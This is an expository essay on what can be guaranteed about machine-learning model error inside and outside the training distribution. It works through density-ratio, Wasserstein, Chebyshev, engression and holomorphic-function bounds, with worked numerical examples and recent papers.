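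Engineers face a similar limit when they make a "95/95" statement, a claim with 95% confidence that at least 95% of cases meet a criterion. Fifty-nine random tests without a failure are enough to support one, because if more than 5% of cases failed, the chance of 59 passes in a row would be below 5%. *Targeted search shows that random-device testing underestimates worst-case error* (2026) studies simulated hardware that computes with waves, where every device differs slightly within manufacturing tolerances. The paper points out that a 95/95 statement does not give the error of the worst device within those tolerances.

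Large errors may also coincide with extreme outcomes, which often matter most. *A numerical study into neural network surrogate model performance for uncertainty propagation* (2026) tested networks that predict temperatures in a system with highly variable properties. The errors for the most extreme samples were about ten times the average error. An engineer using such a network to estimate the risk of overheating therefore needs to know its error on extreme samples, for which the average error is a poor substitute.

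### Rare slices of the training distribution

A model with the lowest possible loss on its training data may have learned nothing about a very rare part of the training distribution. Suppose a lock has 20 dials with ten digits each, and only one combination opens it. A training set contains a million random combinations, each labelled "opened" or "stayed shut". The chance that it includes the right combination is about 10⁻¹⁴. A model that always predicts "stayed shut" almost certainly fits every example, and its L2 error over the whole training distribution is only 10⁻¹⁰.

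Training makes a flexible model accurate on common inputs because errors there raise the loss. If a slice of the distribution has probability q, a training set of n examples contains about nq from that slice. When nq is far below one, the training set usually has no examples from the slice to correct the model's predictions there. More data helps only if n becomes comparable to 1/q. For a slice with probability 10⁻²⁰, an L2 error of 0.001 over the whole distribution only limits the root-mean-square error on the slice to 10 million, which is too loose to be useful when the label is either 0 or 1.

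Such slices are common when an outcome requires many conditions to hold at once. Each extra dial makes the right combination ten times rarer, so its probability falls exponentially with the number of dials. If the training data come from random play, the probability of a sequence of correct moves in a game also falls exponentially with its length.

People can disagree about whether the right combination is OOD, because the training process can produce it but the training set almost certainly doesn't contain it. By the statistical definition, it is in-distribution if it is drawn at random and OOD if a locksmith enters it on purpose, though the model makes the same mistake in both cases.

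Asking a generative model for a rare outcome has the same effect as the locksmith's choice. Suppose a model learns the joint distribution of combinations and outcomes, and we ask it for a combination that opens the lock. A perfect model would give a correct one, so sampling under a rare condition can solve a search problem. But a model fitted to the million records could spread the tiny probability of "opened" over any combinations at all and still match the training distribution almost perfectly, so a close match on average doesn't guarantee that samples conditioned on such a rare outcome are correct.

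Models can still succeed on rare slices. A linear function that is accurate on common inputs can also be accurate on rare ones, because the same few coefficients determine its output on both. Image generators can also produce convincing pictures of combinations of objects that were probably absent from their training data. Success depends on whether the model's structure carries over from common inputs to rare ones. The lock has no such structure, since knowing that a million combinations fail doesn't help identify which of the others works.

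### What average bounds are good for

A bound on the average error is most useful when a model makes many predictions on draws from the training distribution and the costs of its errors add up. If the cost of each error is proportional to the square of the error, the expected cost per prediction is proportional to the squared L2 error. A company that forecasts electricity demand every hour could then use the squared L2 error to estimate the yearly cost of its errors, provided the pattern of demand stays the same. That estimate already includes rare large errors, weighted by their probability.

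Markov's inequality also limits the expected number of large errors. With an L2 error of 0.001, at most one input in 10,000 can have an error above 0.1. Over 1,000 predictions, the chance of any such error is at most 10%, which may be acceptable for film recommendations but not for doses of a dangerous drug. Over a million predictions, there could be up to 100 such errors on average.

These limits apply to the true L2 error, which a test set only estimates. In the 100-dimensional ball, a model with a true L2 error of 0.005 would usually have a measured error of zero on 10,000 test points. A confidence limit for the average error has to allow for rare failures that the test missed, which requires a known maximum error or some other assumption about the tail of the error distribution.

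## What can be guaranteed beyond the training data?

A low average error over the training distribution doesn't by itself limit the error on data from a different distribution. A guarantee for such data requires a known relation between the two distributions, an assumption about the function the model is learning, or both.

### The density-ratio bound

The simplest guarantee uses the density ratio q/p, where q is the test density and p is the training density. Take any measure of loss that can't be negative, such as the squared error. Suppose the relation between inputs and labels stays the same, and the test distribution puts no probability where the training distribution puts none. Then

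E_test[loss] = E_train[(q/p) × loss] ≤ max(q/p) × E_train[loss].

The equality holds because weighting each training input by its density ratio turns an average over the training distribution into an average over the test distribution. Replacing every ratio with the largest one can only increase the result. The expected training loss is the average loss over fresh draws from the training distribution, which can be much higher than the loss on the training set if the model is overfitted.

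Suppose the training inputs are uniform on [0, 1] and the test inputs are uniform on [0, 0.1]. The training density is 1 and the test density is 10, so the expected test loss is at most 10 times the expected training loss. The test loss reaches this limit if the model makes errors only on inputs between 0 and 0.1.

Suppose instead that the test inputs are uniform on [0, 1.1]. The ratio is about 0.91 up to 1 but infinite between 1 and 1.1, where the training density is zero. The bound gives no limit, even though only one test input in 11 falls in the new region. If the loss can't exceed 1, as when it counts wrong answers, these inputs add at most 1/11 to the average. Squared error has no such cap, so a model could be perfect on [0, 1] and still have an arbitrarily large expected test loss.

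The bound can also be loose when the ratio is finite. In the blood-pressure example, the average error rose from 4.6 to 9.4 with older patients, but the largest ratio is 9, so the bound allows an average error of up to 41.4. With many features, even a small change can produce a huge ratio. If the training inputs are uniform in a 100-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, and the test inputs are uniform in a smaller cube inside it with sides of length 0.9, the ratio is 1/0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 38,000.

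A guarantee is sometimes possible even when the ratio of test density to training density is unbounded. If the training data follow N(0, 1) and the test data follow N(1, 1), the ratio grows without limit, but very high ratios are rare. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average absolute error on the test distribution is at most the root-mean-square ratio, here √e ≈ 1.65, times the root-mean-square error on the training distribution. This method gives no bound for test inputs outside the training support.

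### Wasserstein bounds add a penalty for distance

The density ratio ignores how far apart points are, so it treats inputs at 1.001 and 1,000 alike if both are outside the support. The Wasserstein distance takes distance into account. It is the smallest average distance we would have to move probability to turn one distribution into the other. For example, we can turn the uniform distribution on [0, 1] into the one on [0, 1.1] by moving each point x to 1.1x, an average distance of 0.05.

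Suppose the true function changes by at most L₁ per unit of distance and the model by at most L₂. The error then changes by at most L₁ + L₂ per unit. If we pair each test point with the training point that we moved there, we get

average test error ≤ average training error + (L₁ + L₂) × W,

where W is the Wasserstein distance and the errors are absolute. The table compares the two bounds for an average training error of 0.001 and slopes of at most 1.

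| Test inputs, uniform on | Density-ratio bound | Wasserstein bound |
|---|---|---|
| [0, 0.1] | 0.01 | 0.901 |
| [0, 1.1] | None | 0.101 |
| [1, 2] | None | 2.001 |

The density-ratio bound is much better when the test inputs fall in a small part of the training support. Of the two, only the Wasserstein bound applies when test inputs fall outside the training support, but its penalty soon exceeds any acceptable error as the test distribution moves away from the training distribution.

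*Into the Danger Zone* (Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang, 2026) describes additive bounds like this as standard in the theory of distribution shift, but criticises them as useful only for small shifts. The penalty doesn't shrink as the model improves. Even if more data reduced the training error to zero, the bound for [0, 1.1] would still be 0.1. The penalty also grows with the number of features. Extending every side of a cube by 10% moves points about ten times as far with 100 features as with one.

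The bound allows for an error that grows at the maximum rate across the whole range, which is often impossible. If a model is exactly right on [0, 1], its error can only start to grow at 1. The largest possible average error on [0, 1.1] is then about 0.009, an eleventh of the bound.

### A uniform bound can fail just outside the data

A uniform bound on the training region is stronger than a bound on the L2 error, because it rules out narrow spikes inside the region. But it doesn't limit the error outside. Suppose a model's error on [−1, 1] is 0.001 × T₁₀(x), where T₁₀ is the Chebyshev polynomial of degree 10. Inside the interval, T₁₀(cos θ) = cos 10θ, so the polynomial oscillates between −1 and 1 and the error never exceeds 0.001. For x above 1, the formula is

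T₁₀(x) = ½(ζ¹⁰ + ζ⁻¹⁰), where ζ = x + √(x² − 1).

At x = 1.5, ζ is about 2.618 and T₁₀ is about 7,563, so the error is about 7.6.

| x | Error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 |
| 1.1 | 0.042 |
| 1.5 | 7.6 |
| 2 | 262 |

Testing the model at more points in [−1, 1] would not reveal the problem, because the error there is tiny. Knowing the form of the error would help a little. Among polynomials of degree at most 10 that stay between −1 and 1 on this interval, none is larger at 1.5 than T₁₀. So if we knew the error was a polynomial of degree at most 10, an error of at most 0.001 throughout the interval would guarantee an error of at most 7.6 at 1.5. To guarantee at most 0.001 at 1.5, we would need an error of at most about 10⁻⁷ throughout the interval. Without a limit on the degree, no error bound above zero on the interval would be small enough.

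### Why the data can't choose the continuation

Knowing a function perfectly on an interval doesn't determine its values elsewhere. For example, one function might equal sin x everywhere, and another might equal sin x up to π and sin x + (x − π)³ beyond it. Both look smooth at π, and no observation below π can distinguish them.

Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, prove a version of this for functions that nearly agree and data with noise. Suppose one of two known functions produced the labels, and their root-mean-square difference over the training distribution is at most ε. We observe n inputs from the training region, which they call the window, and each label has normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. Then for any test that tries to identify the right function, the probability of success for at least one of the two functions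 is at most

Φ(√n × ε / (2σ)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The limit applies to every method that uses only data from the window, including cross-validation, which fits a model on part of the data and scores it on the rest.

If ε is 0.01 and σ is 1, the limit is 52% for 100 observations, which is barely better than guessing. It is 69% for 10,000 observations and almost 100% for a million. The proposition therefore doesn't rule out telling two nearly equal functions apart with enough data. But if they agree exactly in the window, ε is zero and the limit is 50% for any amount of data.

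Aguilar and colleagues illustrate the problem with networks that learned sin x from inputs between −π and π and made predictions between π and 3π. All the networks had five hidden layers of 256 units. One received x, and another received sin x and cos x, called Fourier features. The table gives the average absolute error as a percentage of the average size of sin x.

| Network's input | Error in the window | Error outside |
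|---|---|---|
| x | 0.3% | 155.9% |
| (sin x, cos x) | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Outside the window, the network that received x did worse than predicting zero everywhere, which would have an error of 100%. Inside the window, its errors were the same as those of the network that succeeded, so they could not have been used to predict the failure.

Aguilar and colleagues acknowledge that the proposition gives no useful limit here, because these data had no noise. They compare the sine with its degree-9 Taylor polynomial, which differs from it by at most about 0.007 in the window but reaches about 796 at 3π, where the sine is zero. Exact data can distinguish these two functions. The experiment therefore shows, unlike the proposition, that ordinary training doesn't find the right continuation even when the data could rule out an obvious competitor.

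### What the Fourier features assume

Fourier features work here because they build in the assumption that the function repeats every 2π. The inputs x and x + 2π have the same sine and cosine, so the network must give them the same output. If the training inputs are uniform on [−π, π] and the test inputs are uniform on [π, 3π], the features map both distributions to the uniform distribution on the same circle. The supports overlap only at π in the original coordinate, but the density ratio in the feature space is 1 everywhere. The density-ratio bound then guarantees that the expected test loss equals the expected training loss, provided the labels also repeat every 2π.

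Aguilar and colleagues describe the change as turning extrapolation into interpolation. This isn't quite true by the convex-hull definition, because new points on a circle lie outside the hull of the training points on it, as in the ring road example. The new inputs are familiar because their distribution overlaps with that of the training data.

If the true function is the Taylor polynomial, the same network has an error of 99.8% outside the window. A slightly wrong period also increases the error there. In an experiment with periodic functions of several variables, the root-mean-square error outside the window was 0.008 with the correct features and 0.258 with features whose frequency was 10% too low. Inside the window, the features with the wrong frequency had the lower error (0.004 compared with 0.008), so choosing by fit to the training data would have selected them.

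A model with the right features may still extrapolate poorly if it doesn't combine them correctly. Kepler's third law makes the logarithm of a planet's orbital period a linear function of the logarithms of its distance from its star and the star's mass. Aguilar and colleagues fitted models to 1,881 planets less than half the Earth–Sun distance from their stars, then tested them on 481 planets farther out. A linear regression on the logarithms had an error of 3.8%, and its estimated exponents for distance and mass were 1.493 and −0.493, close to the theoretical 1.5 and −0.5. A neural network with the same inputs had an error of 60.9%, because nothing constrained it to stay linear beyond the training data.

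Every method extrapolates in some way, even if the user doesn't choose how. Shen and Meinshausen (2023) note in *Engression* that random forests and other tree-based methods usually predict a constant beyond the data. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) review earlier proofs that ReLU networks eventually continue in straight lines. Pretraining can also bias a model toward one continuation. When Aguilar and colleagues tested TimesFM, a pretrained forecasting model, it continued the data roughly as a sine wave even when the data came from the Taylor polynomial.

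Data from just outside the window can help choose between candidate functions. If two functions differ by at least r × u at distance u beyond the edge, their mean squared difference over a strip of width δ starting at the edge is at least r²δ²/3. A strip of width √3 × ε/r therefore gives a root-mean-square difference of at least ε, which is the maximum allowed over the whole window. For ε = 0.01 and r = 0.1, the strip is about 0.17 wide.

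Aguilar and colleagues compared cross-validation with validation on a strip beyond the training window in 300 trials with the sine function. Cross-validation chose the Fourier features in 244 trials and a polynomial in the other 56, while validation on the strip chose the Fourier features every time. But validation on the strip requires labels from outside the window, so it extends the data. Two functions that agree in the strip can also still diverge beyond it.

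### Extrapolation uncertainty

We can measure how much an assumption about a function restricts its values outside the training support. Shen and Meinshausen consider pairs of functions in a class that agree exactly on the training support. They define the extrapolation uncertainty of the class at distance δ as the largest possible disagreement between two such functions at any point within δ of that support.

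| Class of functions | Extrapolation uncertainty at distance δ |
|---|---|
| Linear | 0 |
| Lipschitz with constant L | 2Lδ |
| Monotone | Infinite |

A linear function is determined everywhere by its values on the support, unless the data fail to vary in some direction. A function with Lipschitz constant L can change by at most Lδ between the edge of the support and a point at distance δ, so two such functions that agree on the support can differ by up to 2Lδ at that point. A monotone function can't switch between rising and falling outside the support, but it can rise or fall at any rate.

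The centre of the ring road is 10 kilometres from the training support. If traffic speed changes by at most 2 kilometres an hour per kilometre, two cities with identical ring-road traffic can differ by 2 × 2 × 10 = 40 kilometres an hour at the centre. Under a Lipschitz assumption like this one alone, the worst-case error grows with distance from the training support, and a better bound requires a stronger assumption.

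An extrapolation uncertainty of zero doesn't guarantee a small error, because the definition assumes perfect knowledge of the function on the support. Polynomials of degree at most 10 have an uncertainty of zero, because 11 exact values determine such a polynomial everywhere. But as the Chebyshev example shows, two of them can stay within 0.001 of each other on [−1, 1] and still differ by 7.6 at x = 1.5. A practical guarantee also has to limit how fast small errors grow outside the support.

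### Engression uses noise to see past the edge

Shen and Meinshausen found that monotone functions can become predictable outside the support if the noise enters in the right place. Most regression models assume that noise is added to the output, so that Y = g(X) + η, where g is the function we want to learn and η is the noise. They consider a model in which noise is added to the input instead:

Y = g(X + η).

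A label observed at x then gives the value of g at x + η, which can lie beyond the largest training input.

Suppose g(x) = x², the training inputs run from 0.5 to 1, and the noise added to each input before applying g is uniform between −0.5 and 0.5. We don't know g or the noise distribution, only that g is increasing and that the noise has a median of zero. The median label at each input x is then g(x), so we can find g throughout the training range. At x = 0.5, the 90th percentile of the labels is 0.81, which is also the median label at x = 0.9. So the 90th percentile of the noise must be 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. At x = 1, the 90th percentile of the labels is 1.96, so g(1.4) = 1.96, even though no training input is above 1.

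An ordinary regression would miss this information because it estimates only the average label at each input. Shen and Meinshausen's method, engression, learns the whole distribution of labels. A neural network receives the input x together with random numbers ε and returns a simulated label g(x, ε). Training minimises

E|Y − g(X, ε)| − ½ E|g(X, ε) − g(X, ε′)|,

where ε and ε′ are independent. The first term rewards simulated labels that are close to the real ones, and the second rewards variety among them. If the network is flexible enough, the total is lowest when the simulated labels have the same distribution as the real ones.

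Suppose each label is produced by adding noise to the input and then applying a function g. If g is strictly monotone and twice differentiable, and the noise can take arbitrarily large values in both directions, then the distributions of labels inside the support of the training data provably determine those everywhere outside it. If the noise is added to the output of g instead, the extrapolation uncertainty is infinite under the same assumptions about g.

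The theorem assumes that we know the distributions inside the support exactly, but a finite sample contains few extreme noise values. If the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 0.1, a label observed at the edge of the support has only about a 1 in 3.5 million chance of coming from a point more than 0.5 beyond it. More noise helps because it gives us information about g farther outside the support. If the noise has a maximum size, the labels contain no direct information about g beyond that distance from the support.

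Shen and Meinshausen tested the method on air-quality measurements, predicting one pollutant from another. They trained on the lowest quarter of the predictor's values and tested on the rest. Engression predicted well for some distance beyond the edge of the training range and then diverged moderately, while ordinary regression with the same network architectures gave very different predictions from one run to the next. This supports the model for these data, but it doesn't show that noise usually enters through the input.

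Data inside the support can give some evidence about where the noise enters. If the noise enters through the input, labels should vary more where g is steep. But no data inside the support can show that g keeps rising beyond the reach of the noise. For example, a drug's effect might increase with every dose in a trial and then fall at higher doses.

### A version for language models

*Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models* (Cen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to text. A language model normally predicts each token, a word or part of a word, from the exact text before it. In this method, a program first inserts synonyms for some of the words at random positions in that text, and the model predicts the next token from the result. The program does this both in training and when the model generates text, whereas ordinary data augmentation alters only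 the training examples.

Altering the text corresponds to noise in the input, and choosing the next token at random corresponds to noise in the output. Cen and colleagues prove that if the original class of models extrapolates perfectly, it still does after this change, and that if it doesn't, a suitable way of altering the text can make it do so. They also report that in experiments their method consistently improved predictions for unfamiliar text and remained competitive on familiar text.

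"Training support" here means the set of texts that occurred in pretraining, not the support of the training distribution, so a new text drawn from that distribution can count as outside the training support. The theory also requires a measure of distance between texts, such as the Hamming distance, which counts the positions where two texts differ. Texts that are close by this measure can have opposite meanings, such as "the drug is safe" and "the drug is unsafe". The guarantee of perfect extrapolation therefore depends on finding alterations that suit the language, which is harder than inserting synonyms.

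### Holomorphic functions

Adcock and colleagues obtain a stronger guarantee by assuming that the true function is holomorphic. A function is holomorphic on a region of the complex numbers if, around every point c in the region, it equals an infinite sum of the form a₀ + a₁(x − c) + a₂(x − c)² + …, called a power series. Polynomials, exponentials and sines are holomorphic everywhere, while 1/(x + 3) is holomorphic except at −3. A function isn't holomorphic at a kink or a jump.

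Two holomorphic functions that agree on an interval agree throughout any connected region where both are holomorphic. This rules out a function that equals the sine up to π and something else afterwards. But it doesn't prevent small errors from growing, so Adcock and colleagues also need a way to control them.

Polynomials of degree n can approximate the one-feature function 1/(x + 3) on [−1, 1] with an error that falls roughly as 5.83⁻ⁿ. Here 5.83 ≈ 3 + √8 is the value of ζ(x) = x + √(x² − 1) at x = 3, the distance from zero to the singularity. Errors can grow by a factor of about 2.62ⁿ between the training interval and x = 1.5, so the error at 1.5 still falls, roughly as (2.62/5.83)ⁿ. The approximation converges outside the training interval at any distance from zero below 3. But errors in the labels can also grow by about 2.62ⁿ at 1.5, so a high degree is risky if the labels aren't exact.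 Raising the degree slowly as data accumulate limits this growth, but the approximation error then falls much more slowly too.

With many features, Adcock and colleagues avoid this problem by choosing which polynomial terms the model can use. For any two models in the class, they divide the largest difference between the models anywhere in the test region by their L2 difference over the training distribution. The constant Δ is the largest possible value of this ratio. They prove that for suitable functions, there is a set of at most k polynomial terms for which Δ is at most √k. With 100 terms, the largest difference in the test region is therefore at most ten times the L2 difference in training, whereas for a general polynomial of degree 10, the factor at 1.5 is in the thousands. The set leaves out terms that grow too fast in the test region, and the remaining terms still approximate the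 true function well.

### The guarantee and its rate

In the main theorem, the training inputs are uniform in a cube where every feature runs from −1 to 1, and the test inputs lie in a box where feature i runs from −ωᵢ to ωᵢ. Each ωᵢ is at least 1, so the box contains the cube. With m training examples, the largest error in the box is, with high probability, at most

C × (m/log⁴ m)^(1 − 1/p) + a term for errors in the labels,

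where C is a constant and p is a number between 0 and 1. The value of p depends on how quickly the function becomes smoother in later features and on how far the box extends beyond the cube. For p = 1/2, the exponent is −1, so apart from the logarithm, ten times as many examples reduce the bound tenfold.

This bound is uniform, so it holds for every test distribution whose support lies in the box. It applies even if all the test inputs are at a single corner outside the training support, where the density ratio is infinite. If the labels are exact, it also tends to zero as the training set grows, unlike the Wasserstein penalty.

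With one feature, avoiding instability makes the error fall much more slowly outside the data than inside. With infinitely many features, the error already falls slowly inside the data, and extending the box beyond the data by a suitable constant amount doesn't change the rate. Adcock and colleagues call this a blessing of high dimensionality. The box can even extend increasingly far for later features if the function depends on them smoothly enough, although the rate is then slower.

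The bound describes how the error eventually falls as the number of examples m grows, but it is less informative about the error for a given training set. For a million examples, m/log⁴ m is only about 27 if the logarithm is natural. Label errors also limit the guarantee. If every label can be wrong by up to χ and p is 1/2, the smallest error bound the theorem can give is proportional to χ^(2/3), which is about 10⁻⁴ times a constant for label errors of 10⁻⁶.

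The allowed box can be fairly small. In one example, a product of 32 fractions, the function is holomorphic in cubes with ω up to 3, but the theorem guarantees convergence only for ω below 1.343. With m examples, the formula for the rate gives an error of about m^(−0.41) for ω = 1.1 and m^(−0.15) for ω = 1.2, ignoring logarithmic factors. Halving the error would therefore require about five or six times as many examples for ω = 1.1 and over 100 times as many for ω = 1.2.

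### What the experiments add

In the experiments, the methods converged over larger regions than the theorem covers. For the product of fractions, an adaptive polynomial method still converged at ω = 1.8, and it converged faster than the guaranteed rate in every test outside the training cube.

Adcock and colleagues also trained ordinary neural networks on engineering formulas. For a formula describing an electrical circuit, the error after training on m examples fell as about m^(−0.4) inside the training cube and m^(−0.19) in a box 30% wider. Ten times as many examples therefore reduced the error by a factor of about 2.5 inside the cube and 1.5 in the wider box. For a formula describing a piston, the exponent was −0.44 inside the cube and −0.21 in a box 40% wider. The formulas remained holomorphic throughout these boxes, so the experiments didn't test what happens when that assumption fails.

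Another experiment used a network that predicts how a fluid's motion develops from its initial state. The researchers trained it on smooth initial states and tested it on rougher ones. The test error still fell as the training set grew, and was far smaller than the Wasserstein distance between the training and test distributions.

The experiments don't test the theorems directly, because the methods differ. The polynomial method in the theorem requires fitting a separate model for every possible set of terms, which is impractical. The theorem for neural networks uses specially designed networks whose hidden weights can take only certain values. The fluid experiment also used normally distributed inputs, which fall outside the theory because their support is unbounded.

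The methods in the theorems also require the box to choose a suitable set of terms, so the user has to estimate the support of the test distribution in advance. An engineer may be able to do this if a machine has known operating limits, but someone who deploys a model for the public usually can't. The methods in the experiments worked without this information, and Adcock and colleagues leave the explanation as an open problem.

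An exact match with the mechanism that produced the data is sufficient but not necessary for accurate predictions in a limited region outside the training data. In Adcock and colleagues' theorem, the polynomials are only approximations, but their errors outside the training data still tend to zero. This conflicts with a broader claim by Rocha and colleagues, who argue that a model generalises outside its training distribution only if its internal representation is structurally equivalent to that mechanism. They expect the errors of any fitted approximation to diverge outside the data, which is a reasonable warning about ReLU networks and curved functions far from the data.

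Holomorphy is still a strong assumption, and data from the training region can't confirm that it holds elsewhere. Suppose engineers measure how far a beam bends under loads of up to one tonne, but the beam would break at 1.2 tonnes. A holomorphic function may fit the measurements perfectly, and a model based on them would predict a little more bending at 1.3 tonnes.

### Distributions or geometry?

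The guarantees use different information about the data. The table compares what each one requires.

| Guarantee | Information about the data | Assumption about the function |
|---|---|---|
| Density-ratio bound | The largest ratio of the two densities | None, if labels depend on inputs in the same way |
| Wasserstein bound | Both distributions and the distances between points | Limited slope |
| Extrapolation uncertainty | Distance from the training support | Membership of a stated class |
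| Engression | Distribution of labels at each training input | Monotone, with noise in the input |
| Adcock and colleagues' bound | Uniform training data and a box containing the test support | Holomorphic, and smoother in later features |

Only the density-ratio bound is purely statistical. It doesn't depend on distances, and the ratio, like any likelihood ratio, stays the same when the coordinates change. The bound also covers the many new points that lie outside the convex hull of the training set. If the distribution hasn't changed, the ratio is 1, and the expected loss is the same as before even if every new point lies outside the hull. The bound gives no limit on the loss at the centre of the ring road, even though that point lies inside the hull.

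The other guarantees combine statistical information with geometric information about distances, supports or boxes. None of them depends on whether a point lies inside the convex hull of the training set.

The hull provides a guarantee if we know that the true function is convex, meaning that its value at a weighted average of points is never more than the weighted average of its values at those points. Suppose the labels at (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4) are exactly 0, 8 and 8. The point (1, 1) is the average of these points with weights 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, so its label is at most 4. This bound holds whatever the training and test distributions are.

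Outside the hull, convexity puts no upper limit on the label. The distance from a point to the hull is a convex function that is zero inside the hull, so adding any positive multiple of it to the true function keeps the function convex and changes no training labels. The label at (3, 3), which is √2 from the hull, could therefore be arbitrarily high.
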